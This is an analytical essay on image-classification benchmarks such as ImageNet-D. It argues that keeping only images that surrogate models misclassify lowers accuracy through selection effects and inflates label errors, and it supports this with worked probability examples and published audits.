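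Images can be generated without keeping only those that models get wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that ImageNet-D lowers accuracy more than three earlier projects that modified existing datasets (ImageNet-E, LANCE and Dataset Interfaces), and note that ImageNet-D keeps only the most challenging images. The comparison is weak evidence on whether generated images are harder than edited ones, because selecting the hardest images lowers accuracy whatever their source.

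### The generator and the surrogates are related

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the same kind of text encoder to process the prompt. If the generator and the surrogates used the same text encoder, the surrogates would be classifying images that their own encoder had helped generate.

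Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different but closely related encoder. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 relied on OpenAI's CLIP. According to Willison's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, version 2.0 replaced it with OpenCLIP. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) credits OpenCLIP to LAION, a group that publishes large open collections of captioned images. Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, a page for a variant of the model, describes the encoder as "fixed", meaning that training the generator did not alter it. The encoder therefore keeps whatever associations it learned from captions. The CLIP surrogates in ImageNet-D are OpenAI's own, trained by the same method on a different collection.

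Because of this relationship, the generator may tend to draw objects with the features that CLIP-like models associate with their names, which would make the pool unusually easy for the CLIP surrogates. That might be one reason the CLIP model mentioned above got around 94% of the pool right.

The filter could also remove some of the generator's mistakes when the generator and the surrogate link a word to the same wrong meaning. Suppose the label "crane" means the machine, but the generator draws the bird. A CLIP surrogate that also links "crane" to the bird would match the picture to the label and count as correct, so the filter would remove the bad image, though only by accident. If the generator and the surrogate linked the word to different meanings, more such images would reach the human checkers.

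Alternatively, both models might give too much weight to the background. If the prompt includes "badminton court", the generator might draw the plunger with strings and a racket's frame. CLIP would then classify the image as "tennis racket" partly because it does contain something like a racket. The failure would look like a shortcut in the classifier, even though much of it came from the generator.

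The ImageNet-trained ResNet50 offers some protection, because it has no text encoder and also had to misclassify every image that was kept. It can't prevent the last problem, since a plunger that looks like a racket would probably mislead any classifier. Zhang and colleagues did not test for these effects. One could test for them by giving the same prompts to a generator whose text encoder is not a CLIP model and checking whether the same pairs produce failures. This would be possible because their procedure works with any text-to-image generator.

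### Steering the generator towards errors

One can also alter the generation process until a classifier misclassifies the resulting image, instead of generating many images and discarding most of them. The classifier that guides this process is also a surrogate.

#### Changing the word: SD-NAE

Lin, Zhang and colleagues did this in *SD-NAE* (2023) by changing the numbers that represent one word of the prompt. For "A high-quality image of a cat", the method keeps the starting noise fixed and gradually shifts the numbers for "cat". It looks for the shifted word ê that minimizes

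L(F(G(z, ê)), y) + λ · R(ê, e).

G(z, ê) is the image that the generator draws from starting noise z, and F is the classifier. The term L is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer y. R measures how far the shifted word ê has moved from the original word e and is meant to keep the picture a cat, and λ sets the weight of R. Because the generator redraws the whole image at each step, the color, background and viewing angle can change.

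Lin and colleagues used a small version of Stable Diffusion and one ResNet-50. They started with 100 random ImageNet classes, dropped those in which the ResNet-50 classified fewer than 90% of plain generated images correctly, and chose ten of the remaining 25 by hand. For each class, they took 20 images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly and ran up to 20 steps of steering on each. A run succeeded if any step produced an image that still showed the right object but that the ResNet-50 misclassified. Of the 200 runs, 43.5% succeeded, compared with only 10% when they shifted the starting noise instead of the word.

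Lin and colleagues tested these images only on the classifier that had guided their generation, so the 43.5% does not measure how often they fool other classifiers. Each run also had up to 20 chances to succeed, and they did not compare the results with 20 random shifts of the same size, which would have fooled the classifier some of the time.

Filtering may also take less computation. Successful SD-NAE runs needed 9.66 steps on average. If the others used all 20, the method generated about 36 images for every success. Filtering plain images would yield about one failure in 33, even with a classifier that is 97% accurate on them. In 75 of the 100 classes that Lin and colleagues began with, their classifier failed on more than one plain image in ten. However, some of those failures will have been badly drawn images, which SD-NAE's success count excludes. Even with a plain prompt, 8 of 100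 broccoli images looked unnatural. Steering seems most useful for classes that a classifier almost never gets wrong.

Later work improved the success rate. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) reports a misclassification rate of 79%, which it describes as an improvement of 35% over the best earlier method. That method is probably SD-NAE, whose rate is 35.5 points lower. The paper uses momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. *VENOM* (2025) also uses momentum, and varies the strength of the steering as the image forms, because earlier methods had raised the success rate but lowered image quality.

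#### Mixing two classes: NatADiff

Another approach, classifier guidance, leaves the prompt unchanged and uses the classifier to adjust the image at each step of noise removal. This can produce an ordinary pixel attack, a change that fools the classifier that guided it but has little to do with what the picture shows. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) shows that the images with and without the adjustment look almost the same.

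NatADiff tries to put visible features of the wrong class into the image. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once without a prompt and once with it. The difference between the two predictions, v, points towards images that fit the prompt. Ordinary generation adds ω · v to the prediction without a prompt, where ω sets how closely the image should follow the words. NatADiff splits this between two prompts:

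(1 − μ) · ω · v(burger) + μ · ρ · v(banana and burger).

The true class here is "burger" and the wrong class is "banana". The weight μ starts at 0.2, and ρ sets the strength of the mixed prompt. NatADiff also adds the classifier's push, averaged over several transformed copies of the image, since pixel attacks tend to stop working when an image is cropped or rotated. If the finished image does not fool the classifier, the program can increase both μ and the push and try again.

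Collins and colleagues steered with three different surrogates and tested each batch of images on nine ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average share of images that the eight classifiers other than the surrogate got wrong:

| Method | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Inception-v3 as surrogate | ViT-H as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, a pixel attack on photographs | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Classifier guidance, random wrong class | 31% | 34% | 34% |
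| Classifier guidance, similar wrong class | 39% | 38% | 36% |
| ACA, which alters the content of a photograph | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 64% | 63% | 66% |

The classifiers got about 6% of the unaltered photographs wrong, so the pixel attack hardly transfers. The comparison has no matching figure for plain Stable Diffusion images, which these classifiers may misclassify more often than photographs, but the rows for classifier guidance allow a rough estimate. If that method changes images almost imperceptibly, and such changes rarely transfer, then the other classifiers would probably have got most of the images in that 31% to 34% wrong anyway. In that case, NatADiff with a random wrong class and a ResNet-50 surrogate adds about 20 points, not 52.

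Some of the added errors may not be real errors, because the success rate counts every image whose predicted class differs from the intended one. A picture that mixes a burger with a banana may contain enough banana to make "banana" a reasonable answer. The problem is greater when the wrong class is the one most similar to the true class, because a blend of two similar animals may have no clear label. The version of NatADiff with similar classes targets the easily confused classes that ImageNet-A left out. Collins and colleagues found visible defects in the images behind the 70% in the last column and say that these defects inflate the rate.

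They also measured the Fréchet inception distance between each batch and ImageNet-A, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the distance was 77.3 for random wrong classes, 95.9 for similar ones and 94.7 for the unaltered photographs. The version using similar classes, which transferred better, was therefore no closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs were.

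Steering also makes an unfiltered control harder to set up, because there is no pool of images to sample from. The nearest equivalent is a set of unsteered images made from the same prompts and starting noise. Lin and colleagues had such images, but before steering they kept only those that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, so its error rate on them was necessarily zero.

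## What selection alone does to accuracy

Unlike ImageNet, ImageNet-D shows objects in unusual settings and includes only images that four surrogate models got wrong. Keeping only failures lowers accuracy even when the images are ordinary, and basic probability theory shows how large that effect can be.

### Accuracy on survivors measures how far errors coincide

An image survives if every surrogate gets it wrong. A target's accuracy on the survivors is therefore the probability that it is right, given that all the surrogates are wrong:

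accuracy on survivors = 1 − P(target and all surrogates wrong) / P(all surrogates wrong).

The target's error rate on the surviving images is the share of the pool that survives and that the target gets wrong, divided by the share that survives. Suppose all the surrogates fail on 200 images out of 10,000, so those 200 survive, and the target fails on 150 of them. Its accuracy on the survivors is 25%, regardless of how it does on the other 9,800 images. If it gets all of those right, its accuracy on the whole pool is 98.5%, and if it gets all of them wrong, 0.5%.

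The formula does capture how far the target's errors coincide with those of the surrogates. If the target's errors are independent of the surrogates', it scores exactly as well on the survivors as on the pool. If it makes the same errors as the surrogates, it scores zero. It could also score higher on the survivors than on the pool if it tended to be right where the surrogates were wrong.

### A worked example

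Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 9,000 easy images and 1,000 hard ones. Any model fails on an easy image with probability 0.01 and on a hard image with probability 0.5. For a given type of image, models fail independently of each other. A model therefore fails on about 90 easy images and 500 hard ones, so its accuracy on the whole pool is about 94.1%.

One surrogate leaves those 590 images, 90 easy and 500 hard. A target model of the same strength fails on about one of the easy images and 250 of the hard ones, so it scores 57.5%. A second surrogate removes nearly all the remaining easy images and half the hard ones, leaving 251 images on which the target scores 50.2%. After four surrogates, about 62 images are left, practically all of them hard, and the target scores 50.0%. Further surrogates shrink the set without making it any harder for the target.

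The target's score has fallen by 44 points, although neither the model nor any image has changed. The example also contains no shortcuts. "Hard" only means that half of all models fail, perhaps because of a misleading background, a small object or bad lighting.

Other pools give very different results under the same filter:

| Pool | Accuracy on the whole pool | After one surrogate | After two | After four |
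|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has failure probability 0.059 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 90% have 0.01, 10% have 0.5 | 94.1% | 57.5% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 99.9% have 0.01, 0.1% have 0.5 | 99.0% | 96.7% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| 94.1% have 0, 5.9% have 1 | 94.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of these pools are equally easy overall, yet the target's score after filtering can be 94.1%, about 50% or zero. Hard images are a hundred times rarer in the second of the two middle pools than in the first, but the target ends at the same score in both. The difference shows only in the number of survivors, with four surrogates leaving one image in 160 in the first and one in 16,000 in the second.

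### Why differences in difficulty are enough

Engineers worked out the theory behind this example for safety-critical systems that run several separately written programs side by side, in the hope that they will not all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled how prone such programs are to fail together, using a function they called the intensity of coincident errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their main insight that, because some inputs are more difficult than others, the programs' failures cannot be independent, even if the programmers never spoke to each other.

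In terms of images, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on image x, and let E stand for the average over the pool. Pool accuracy is 1 − E[θ]. If one surrogate and one target are both random draws from the same population of models, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², and the formula becomes

accuracy on survivors = 1 − E[θ²] / E[θ] = pool accuracy − Var(θ) / E[θ].

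Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across images. In the worked example it is 0.0216. Dividing that by the average failure rate of 0.059 gives 0.366, which is the 36.6-point drop in accuracy from 94.1% to 57.5%. The drop is zero only if all images are equally difficult, and in real collections difficulty always varies.

With k surrogates, the accuracy is 1 − E[θᵏ⁺¹] / E[θᵏ]. As k grows, it falls or stays level, approaching the target's accuracy on the hardest images in the pool.

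Surrogates and targets usually come from different populations, such as CLIP models and classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) uses an extension by Littlewood and Miller that gives each way of building a model its own difficulty function. For one surrogate, the covariance between the two functions then replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance measures whether the same images are difficult for both kinds of model. If it is negative, the images kept are easier for the target than the original pool. That seems unlikely for two image classifiers, since a tiny or half-hidden object is presumably difficult for both. But the covariance will often be smaller than the variance within one family, so a target unlike the surrogates should lose less accuracy than one similar to them.

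### ImageNet-D's curve for one to eight surrogates

Zhang and colleagues used trial sets to settle on four surrogates. On these sets, accuracy fell as surrogates were added, but more slowly after the fourth. They tested CLIP ViT-B/16 and two vision-language models, LLaVa and MiniGPT-4. They used varied backgrounds in the trial sets and report the same trend for textures and materials.

The worked example gives a curve of the same general shape, but it flattens sooner because it has only two levels of difficulty. A smoother spread of difficulty comes closer. Suppose that about three quarters of the images are each misclassified by fewer than 1% of models, about 4% by more than half, and the rest by a share in between. A beta distribution with parameters 0.06 and 0.94 has these properties, and under it accuracy after k surrogates is 94% divided by k + 1, which is 47% after one surrogate, 31%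 after two, 19% after four and 10% after eight. The first four surrogates lower accuracy by 75 points and the next four by only 8. These parameters are illustrative and not fitted to ImageNet-D, but they show that a pool on which models score 94% can yield a test set on which equally good models score below 20%, without any assumption about what makes the difficult images difficult.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the falling curve that images several models get wrong can form a challenging test for models not used for filtering. That is fair, since independent errors would have produced a flat line. But nearly any pool of images would produce a falling curve, so the fall is little evidence of anything specific to generated images.

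The slowdown after four surrogates also has more than one possible explanation. The easy images may have run out by then, as in the worked example. Or the later surrogates may have been too similar to the earlier ones to remove much. Five of the eight candidates were CLIP models, and a surrogate that duplicates an earlier one removes nothing. Adding the surrogates in several different orders would help separate these explanations. If the curve always flattens at the same height, the pool has probably run out of easier images.

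### Before filtering, the generated images were easier than photographs

Zhang and colleagues also ran one of the surrogates, CLIP ViT-L/14, on the pool before filtering. It scored 95.79% on the images with varied backgrounds, 94.02% on those with varied textures and 93.75% on those with varied materials, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet's photographs. The pool's images, such as those of leather backpacks and benches in swimming pools, were therefore about 20 points easier overall for this model than ImageNet's photographs.

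This comparison is fair only if both tests cover the same classes. The pool has 113 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, and Zhang and colleagues do not state which classes their ImageNet figures cover. Their ResNet50 scores 65.82% on ImageNet, so it misses about a third of the images, while Guo found that a ResNet-50 misses only about a quarter of the full validation set. The ImageNet figures therefore probably refer to a harder subset, most likely the photographs of the same 113 classes. It is less clear whether the models chose among the same number of answers in both tests. If they chose among 113 classes for the generated images and 1,000 for the photographs, that would account for part of the 20 points.

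CLIP may also have had an advantage on these images because the generator's text encoder is closely related to its own. But this cannot fully explain such gaps, because one also appeared with generators that received a class number instead of a text prompt. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023), a classifier trained on photographs scored 71.11% on images from such generators and 57.67% on ImageNet test photographs. Another possible explanation is that generated images tend to show their object large, centered and in a typical form.

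#### The published drops combine two changes

The accuracy drops that Zhang and colleagues report compare ImageNet with the survivors. Each drop is the sum of two parts:

ImageNet accuracy − survivor accuracy = (ImageNet accuracy − pool accuracy) + (pool accuracy − survivor accuracy).

The drop in accuracy combines the effect of moving from photographs to generated images with the effect of selection, which includes the human check that followed the filter. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on backgrounds, moving to generated images raised accuracy by 21 points. Selection then lowered it by 96 points, to zero, because the filter removed every image that this model got right.

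Zhang and colleagues don't report any target model's accuracy on the unfiltered pool, so we know only the combined effect of the change of images and selection. CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, scores 67.95% on ImageNet and 21.9% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 46 points. If it scored 90% on the pool, the change of images raised its accuracy by 22 points and selection lowered it by 68. If it scored 50%, the change of images lowered its accuracy by 18 points and selection lowered it by another 28.

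The generated images contribute to the drop only if a target does worse on the pool than on ImageNet. This is hard to believe for ViT-B/16, which is closely related to the model that did 20 points better, but more plausible for classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. ResNet101 gets 67.66% on ImageNet but only 32.34% on ObjectNet, so unfamiliar settings lower its accuracy more than CLIP's, and it could do much worse on the pool than on ImageNet.

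ViT-B/16 gets 78.1% of ImageNet-D wrong, or about 3,800 images. These errors make up at most about 3% of the pool, since ImageNet-D itself is at most about 4% of it. ViT-B/16 may have failed on many other generated images, but an image could enter the test only if all four surrogates failed on it.

#### Which type of change is hardest?

The same problem affects comparisons between backgrounds, textures and materials. Backgrounds were the easiest of the three for ViT-L/14 in the unfiltered pool, but they look like the hardest after filtering. All 17 ImageNet-trained classifiers in the full results score lower on the background images that remain than on either of the other types. ViT-L/16, for instance, gets 7.68% on backgrounds and 15.53% on materials.

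These findings are compatible. A low score on the background survivors means that the classifier shares most of the surrogates' errors on backgrounds, even if the surrogates made few. ImageNet-trained classifiers may in fact be less accurate on unusual backgrounds than on unusual materials. Testing them on a random sample of each part of the pool would show whether they are.

### Ordinary photographs filtered by the same rule

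Zhang and colleagues come closest to a control with a set they call ImageNet (Failure). They applied the shared-failure rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the same three targets:

| Target | ImageNet | ImageNet (Failure) | Drop | ImageNet-D | Drop from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 56.9 points | 21.9% | 46.1 points |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 37.9 points | 49.65% | 29.7 points |
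| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 23.6 points | 71.96% | 16.8 points |

The paper tests whether failures on synthetic images transfer to new models as well as failures on natural images do. It describes the scores on the two filtered sets as similar and concludes that synthetic images work about as well and cost less to collect.

The comparison also shows that filtering alone can produce drops of the published size, which the paper does not discuss. ImageNet (Failure) contains no generated backgrounds, textures or materials, and its images come from the same source before and after filtering, so the drop in the fourth column is entirely a selection effect. For all three targets, that drop is larger than the one on ImageNet-D. A 46-point drop on ImageNet-D is therefore not in itself evidence that unusual settings confuse the model.

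The table does not rule out an effect from unusual settings. Wrong labels probably explain part of the lower scores on ImageNet (Failure), since they are common among shared failures and, as far as the paper describes, people had removed them only from ImageNet-D. The two sets also started from pools of very different difficulty. ViT-L/14 alone fails on a quarter of the ImageNet images, compared with 4% to 6% of the generated ones. A filter on the generated pool therefore selects from a much smaller share of the images, and the formula gives no reason to expect the two filtered sets to have the same score.

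Guo's experiments on ImageNet's validation set suggest the same with many more models. He kept the 5,735 photographs (11.5% of the set) that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, then tested 36 models that had played no part in the selection. They scored 22% on these photographs, and 44% on the 444 whose labels he could verify as correct and unambiguous. Wrong and ambiguous labels evidently explain much of the low score, but even well-labeled photographs from a standard test set are quite hard when they are chosen because other models got them wrong.

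#### Selection also changed the question

For LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, filtering also made the question itself harder. These models answer in free text, so Zhang and colleagues had them choose between the correct class and the wrong class to which CLIP ViT-L/14 assigned the highest confidence. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

ViT-L/14 classifies about three in four ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and for those the wrong option is a class it ranked below the correct one. It misclassifies every image that survives the filter, so there the wrong option is always the class it ranked above the correct one. The filtered test therefore has more misleading wrong options as well as different images. This may be why LLaVa scores below 50% on ImageNet (Failure), since random guessing would score about 50% and a model that tends to share ViT-L/14's mistakes would score lower. To measure the effect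 of the images separately, one could retest the filtered images with a randomly chosen wrong class as the second option.

### Regression to the mean

If somebody selects items for their extreme results on an imperfect measurement, a second measurement of the same items will usually be less extreme, because some of the first results were due to luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

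Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an example in ImageNet-v2, a test set Recht and colleagues built to replicate ImageNet's. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, although Recht and colleagues had taken care to match the two sets for difficulty. They did this using each image's *selection frequency*, the share of crowd workers who agree that it shows the labeled object. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew 40% of the new goldfish pictures from the same range.

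However, they estimated each selection frequency from only about ten workers. The new candidates came from Flickr, and most were probably worse than ImageNet's pictures, which had already passed a quality check. A Flickr picture that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely to be a poor picture with lucky votes than an excellent one with unlucky votes, while the opposite was true of an ImageNet picture with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads ten times out of ten and so match the rigged coins, and only further flips can reveal the difference.

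Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each picture. The average selection frequency rose from 71% to 85.2% for ImageNet and from 73% to 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, which they attributed to better-paid and better-screened workers. ImageNet-v2 had been about 2 points ahead and was now 4.5 points behind, so its pictures were in fact harder to recognize. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

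They also checked the explanation on the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap between ImageNet and the replica grew from 12 to 14 points. They then matched on the votes of five workers and compared those votes with the remaining workers' votes on the same pictures. The first five had overestimated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

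#### What this means for survivors

A failure-filtered set keeps only images the surrogates got wrong, so their accuracy on it is zero by construction. This exaggerates how hard the images are, because the surrogates' answers are an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the worked example with one surrogate, 15% of the remaining images are easy ones that the surrogate happened to get wrong, and a new model of equal strength scores 57.5% on the set.

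A classifier gives the same answer every time it is run on the same picture, so the luck in "happened to fail" comes mainly from which models the builders chose. A different choice of four surrogates would have produced a different set of images. Running the same surrogates again shows little of this variation. When Guo gave the 66 classifiers eight new random crops of the images that all of them had failed on, they produced the original label only 0.7% of the time.

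Regression to the mean helps explain why target models do better on the surviving images than the surrogates did, but not why the targets score so far below their usual accuracy. A target's answers play no part in the selection, so its score is an unbiased measurement of its accuracy on the kind of images that survive. The score is misleading when someone uses it to estimate accuracy on all unusual backgrounds, or on all objects in odd materials.

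### Why the survivors alone cannot correct the score

Engstrom and colleagues could correct their comparison without new images by giving more weight to ImageNet-v2 images with high selection frequencies until the mix resembled ImageNet's. This worked because ImageNet-v2 had images across the whole range of selection frequencies. A failure-filtered set has no images that any surrogate got right. Reweighting cannot restore this missing group, so a target model's results on the remaining images are not enough to work out its score on the full pool.

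Newer corrections for selection in benchmarks have the same limit when the items themselves have been filtered. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the "winner's curse" on leaderboards, a form of regression to the mean in which the top-ranked model has probably been a little lucky. Its method repeatedly draws random subsets of the test items, ranks the models on each, and measures how much the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowers the leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. In a test that ranked models on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and scored them on the other half, it reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

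This method corrects for choosing models by their rank. Applied to ImageNet-D, it could show whether the leading model's advantage is partly luck, but it could not correct for the filtering, because every subset it drew would contain only images that the surrogate models got wrong. Choosing models by rank accounted for 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, while filtering lowered the target models' accuracy on ImageNet (Failure) by 24 to 57 points, which suggests that filtering images has a much larger effect.

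Splitting the data also works for filtered items. A builder with eight surrogates could filter with four and use the other four to measure how hard the remaining items are, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with their workers. That would give a fair estimate of the items' difficulty for similar models, but not of how well the models do on the unfiltered pool.

### What an unfiltered control would add

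To separate the effect of selection from that of the generated images, a builder needs to test each target model on an unfiltered control set from the pool. The published accuracy drops lack this measurement. The difference in accuracy between ImageNet and the control would be the effect of the generated images, and the difference between the control and the images that survive filtering would be the effect of selection.

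The control sample need not be large. If a target gets 94% of 2,000 control images right, the standard error is about half a point, far smaller than drops of 17 to 60 points. Most of the work would be the human check. Because people removed badly drawn images from ImageNet-D, people would also have to check the control images by the same rules. Otherwise, the control score would include errors on pictures that do not show the object. The control images must also have the same answer options as the survivors.

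Two changes would make the control more informative. Classes that the surrogates often got wrong are overrepresented among the survivors, so weighting the control to match the survivors' mix of classes would show how much of the selection effect comes from harder classes and how much from harder images within each class. The second change is to add a random sample made from plain prompts such as "A plunger". Because both random samples would come from the same generator, the difference in a target's accuracy between them would measure how much the added background, texture or material lowers accuracy on average.

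## Wrong labels and unclear images among the survivors

A failure filter cannot distinguish a hard image from a mislabeled one. If a surrogate recognises the object in a correctly labeled image, the filter removes it. The filter removes a mislabeled image only if a surrogate makes a mistake that happens to match the wrong label. It therefore removes most correctly labeled images but keeps most mislabeled ones, so label errors that are rare in the pool can be common among the survivors.

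### From 2% of the pool to 48% of the survivors

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images, and 200 of them (2%) do not show the object in the prompt. All the surrogates fail on 90% of these 200 images and on 2% of the 9,800 sound ones. People then check the survivors, catch nine in ten of the bad images and reject no sound ones:

| Stage | Sound images | Images without the object | Share without the object |
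|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| After the filter | 196 | 180 | 48% |
| After the human check | 196 | 18 | 8% |

In general, let π be the share of wrong labels in the pool, c the share of wrongly labeled images that survive, and f the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

π · c / f,

which in this example is 0.02 × 0.90 / 0.0376 = 0.48. A bad image is 45 times as likely to survive the filter as a sound one, and a check that catches nine in ten makes up for only a factor of ten. The finished set still has about four times the pool's error rate.

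More accurate surrogates increase the share of bad images among the survivors, because they remove more of the sound ones. If they all failed on only 0.5% of the sound images, 49 of those would survive along with the same 180 bad ones. The share of bad images would be 79% after the filter and 27% after the human check.

Wrong labels also lower target models' scores. In the original example, a target that gets half the sound survivors right and none of the bad ones scores 26% before the check and 46% after it.

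ImageNet-D's surrogates made so few errors that bad images could account for a large share of them. CLIP ViT-L/14 failed on only 4.2% of the pool's background images. If 2% of those images did not show their object, and CLIP failed on 90% of that 2%, these failures would make up 43% of its errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that generators can draw something other than the prompted class. When they describe the human check, they do not say how many images were rejected, which would have shown how often this happened.

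### Counting the errors on ImageNet

Measuring this effect requires images whose contents people have checked independently of the original labels. Guo used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabeled twice. He relies mainly on ReImageNet, the relabeling by Volkov and colleagues. Its annotators drew a box around every object they noticed, and Guo counts an original label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to its class. By this rule, 11.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Another 30% of the photographs show several labeled objects, and he counts their labels as correct.

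He then built 482 filters from 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Some filters required more models to fail, and others required each model to fail on more crops of the same photograph. He also applied the published rules of ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard, a 2023 benchmark, to the same photographs:

| Photographs kept | Share of all photographs | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
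| All | 100% | 11% |
| Those one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 23.5% | 28% |
| Those at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong | 11.5% | 42% |
| Those ImageNet-D's four surrogates all get wrong | 10.8% | 41% |
| Those all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |
| Those CLIP gets wrong in all 324 crops (ImageNet-Hard's rule) | 3.3% | 54% |

Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% are the kind a test-set builder wants, with a correct label and a single object. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labeled objects, so a model may have named a different one. For 71% of all these photographs, at least one model named something that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture.

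Guo also ranked the photographs by the 66 classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label, a common way to search for label errors. Guo then selected the photographs with the lowest confidence, taking as many as the strictest 66-model filter had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, and 77% were also in the filter's selection. Keeping the images that every model gets wrong is therefore close to running a label-error detector and keeping what it flags.

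#### The curve

For the filters in the table other than ImageNet-Hard's, the share of wrong labels depends mainly on how many photographs survive. One formula fits all 462 filters of this type with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

share of wrong labels ≈ 1.30 · π · f^(−0.47).

ImageNet-D's rule keeps 10.8% of the photographs (f = 0.108). With π = 0.111, the formula gives an error rate of 41%, and Guo measured 41.4%. Halving the share of photographs kept multiplies the error rate by about 1.4.

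ImageNet-Hard's rule can also remove wrongly labeled photographs, because its 324 crops zoom in on different parts of each photograph and one of them may frame something that resembles the wrong label. Among photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified at the center, at least one crop gave the recorded label for 78% of the wrongly labeled ones and 90% of the correctly labeled ones. The extra crops therefore still removed a larger share of the correctly labeled photographs.

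#### Other models, other pools

Guo fitted the curve on the 66 classifiers and used it to predict results for 36 models of other kinds, including CLIP models. The average error was 2.4 points, which is strong evidence that the curve does not depend on one family of models. But the 36 models filtered the same photographs as the 66 classifiers, and the curve was less accurate on new photographs.

People have separately relabeled ImageNet-V2, the replica of ImageNet's test set. Among the photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong, the curve predicted that 27% had wrong labels, and Guo measured the same share. Among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong, it predicted 46%, but he measured 67%.

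It also predicted too few label errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10's labels disagree with the most common human answer, but one of the strictest filters kept 13 pictures, seven of them mislabeled. Guo suggests that CIFAR-10 classifiers rarely get a correctly labeled picture wrong, so the filter keeps few of those.

ImageNet-D's pool may resemble CIFAR-10's in this respect, because CLIP classified about 94% or more of it correctly. If so, the curve would underestimate how strongly the filter concentrated the generator's mistakes. Calculating the actual share requires π, the rate at which Stable Diffusion drew the wrong thing.

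#### Questions about photographs

Guo also tested the curve on VQA v2, a dataset of questions people asked about photographs. Ten annotators answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the annotators gave it. One question asks why an animal's stripe is the way it is. The official answer is "photoshop", which one annotator gave. Others suggested heredity, paint and a birth defect.

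About 19% of the questions have a disputed answer. The share was typically 44% among questions that one vision-language model failed, and it was 66% among those that all six tested models failed. The curve fitted on ImageNet predicted these shares with an average error of 1.6 points. A disputed answer is not necessarily wrong, so the test shows that filtering collects questions on which people disagree, much as earlier work found for AFLite.

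The close fit depends partly on the scoring rule. When the filter used VQA v2's own rule, which accepts any answer that at least three annotators gave, the average error rose to 7.9 points.

Guo plans to release his code and per-image data later, so other researchers cannot yet check the counts.

### ImageNet-Hard kept many errors, and ImageNet-A did not

The tests on ImageNet's photographs measure what the filters do, but published benchmarks also go through human checks. Guo therefore audited two released sets.

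About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet's validation set, so ReImageNet's annotations apply to them. Of the 5,464 images that could be matched to those annotations and decided, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. ImageNet-Hard's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. One annotator judged a random sample of the images from other sources, such as sketches, without seeing any model's answer, and found 41% of the labels wrong among those the annotator could decide.

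The measured effect of these errors on a score depends on how they are corrected. Adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raises the score of the best of Guo's 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5% on the ImageNet half, but the original wrong labels still count as correct. If only the classes actually found in the picture count, the same model goes from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that contain any ImageNet class. It gains credit for answers that the wrong labels had marked as errors, but loses credit for almost as many answers that matched a wrong label. The share of wrong labels therefore does not equal the number of points a model has lost.

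Corrections can still affect a conclusion about robustness. Guo compared each model's score on ImageNet-Hard with the score expected from its accuracy on ImageNet. On average, CLIP-style models scored 3.7 points below the expected score with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected ones. On the half with human corrections alone, they were 12.5 points below with the original labels and still 8.4 points below with the corrected ones.

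For ImageNet-A, by contrast, the same annotator reviewed 200 images and could decide whether the label was right for 140 of them, judging 10% of those labels wrong (95% confidence interval 5–16%). ImageNet's rate of 11.1% and its rate of 6.5% for the same 200 classes both lie within that interval. Guo concludes that the released set has no measurable excess of wrong labels.

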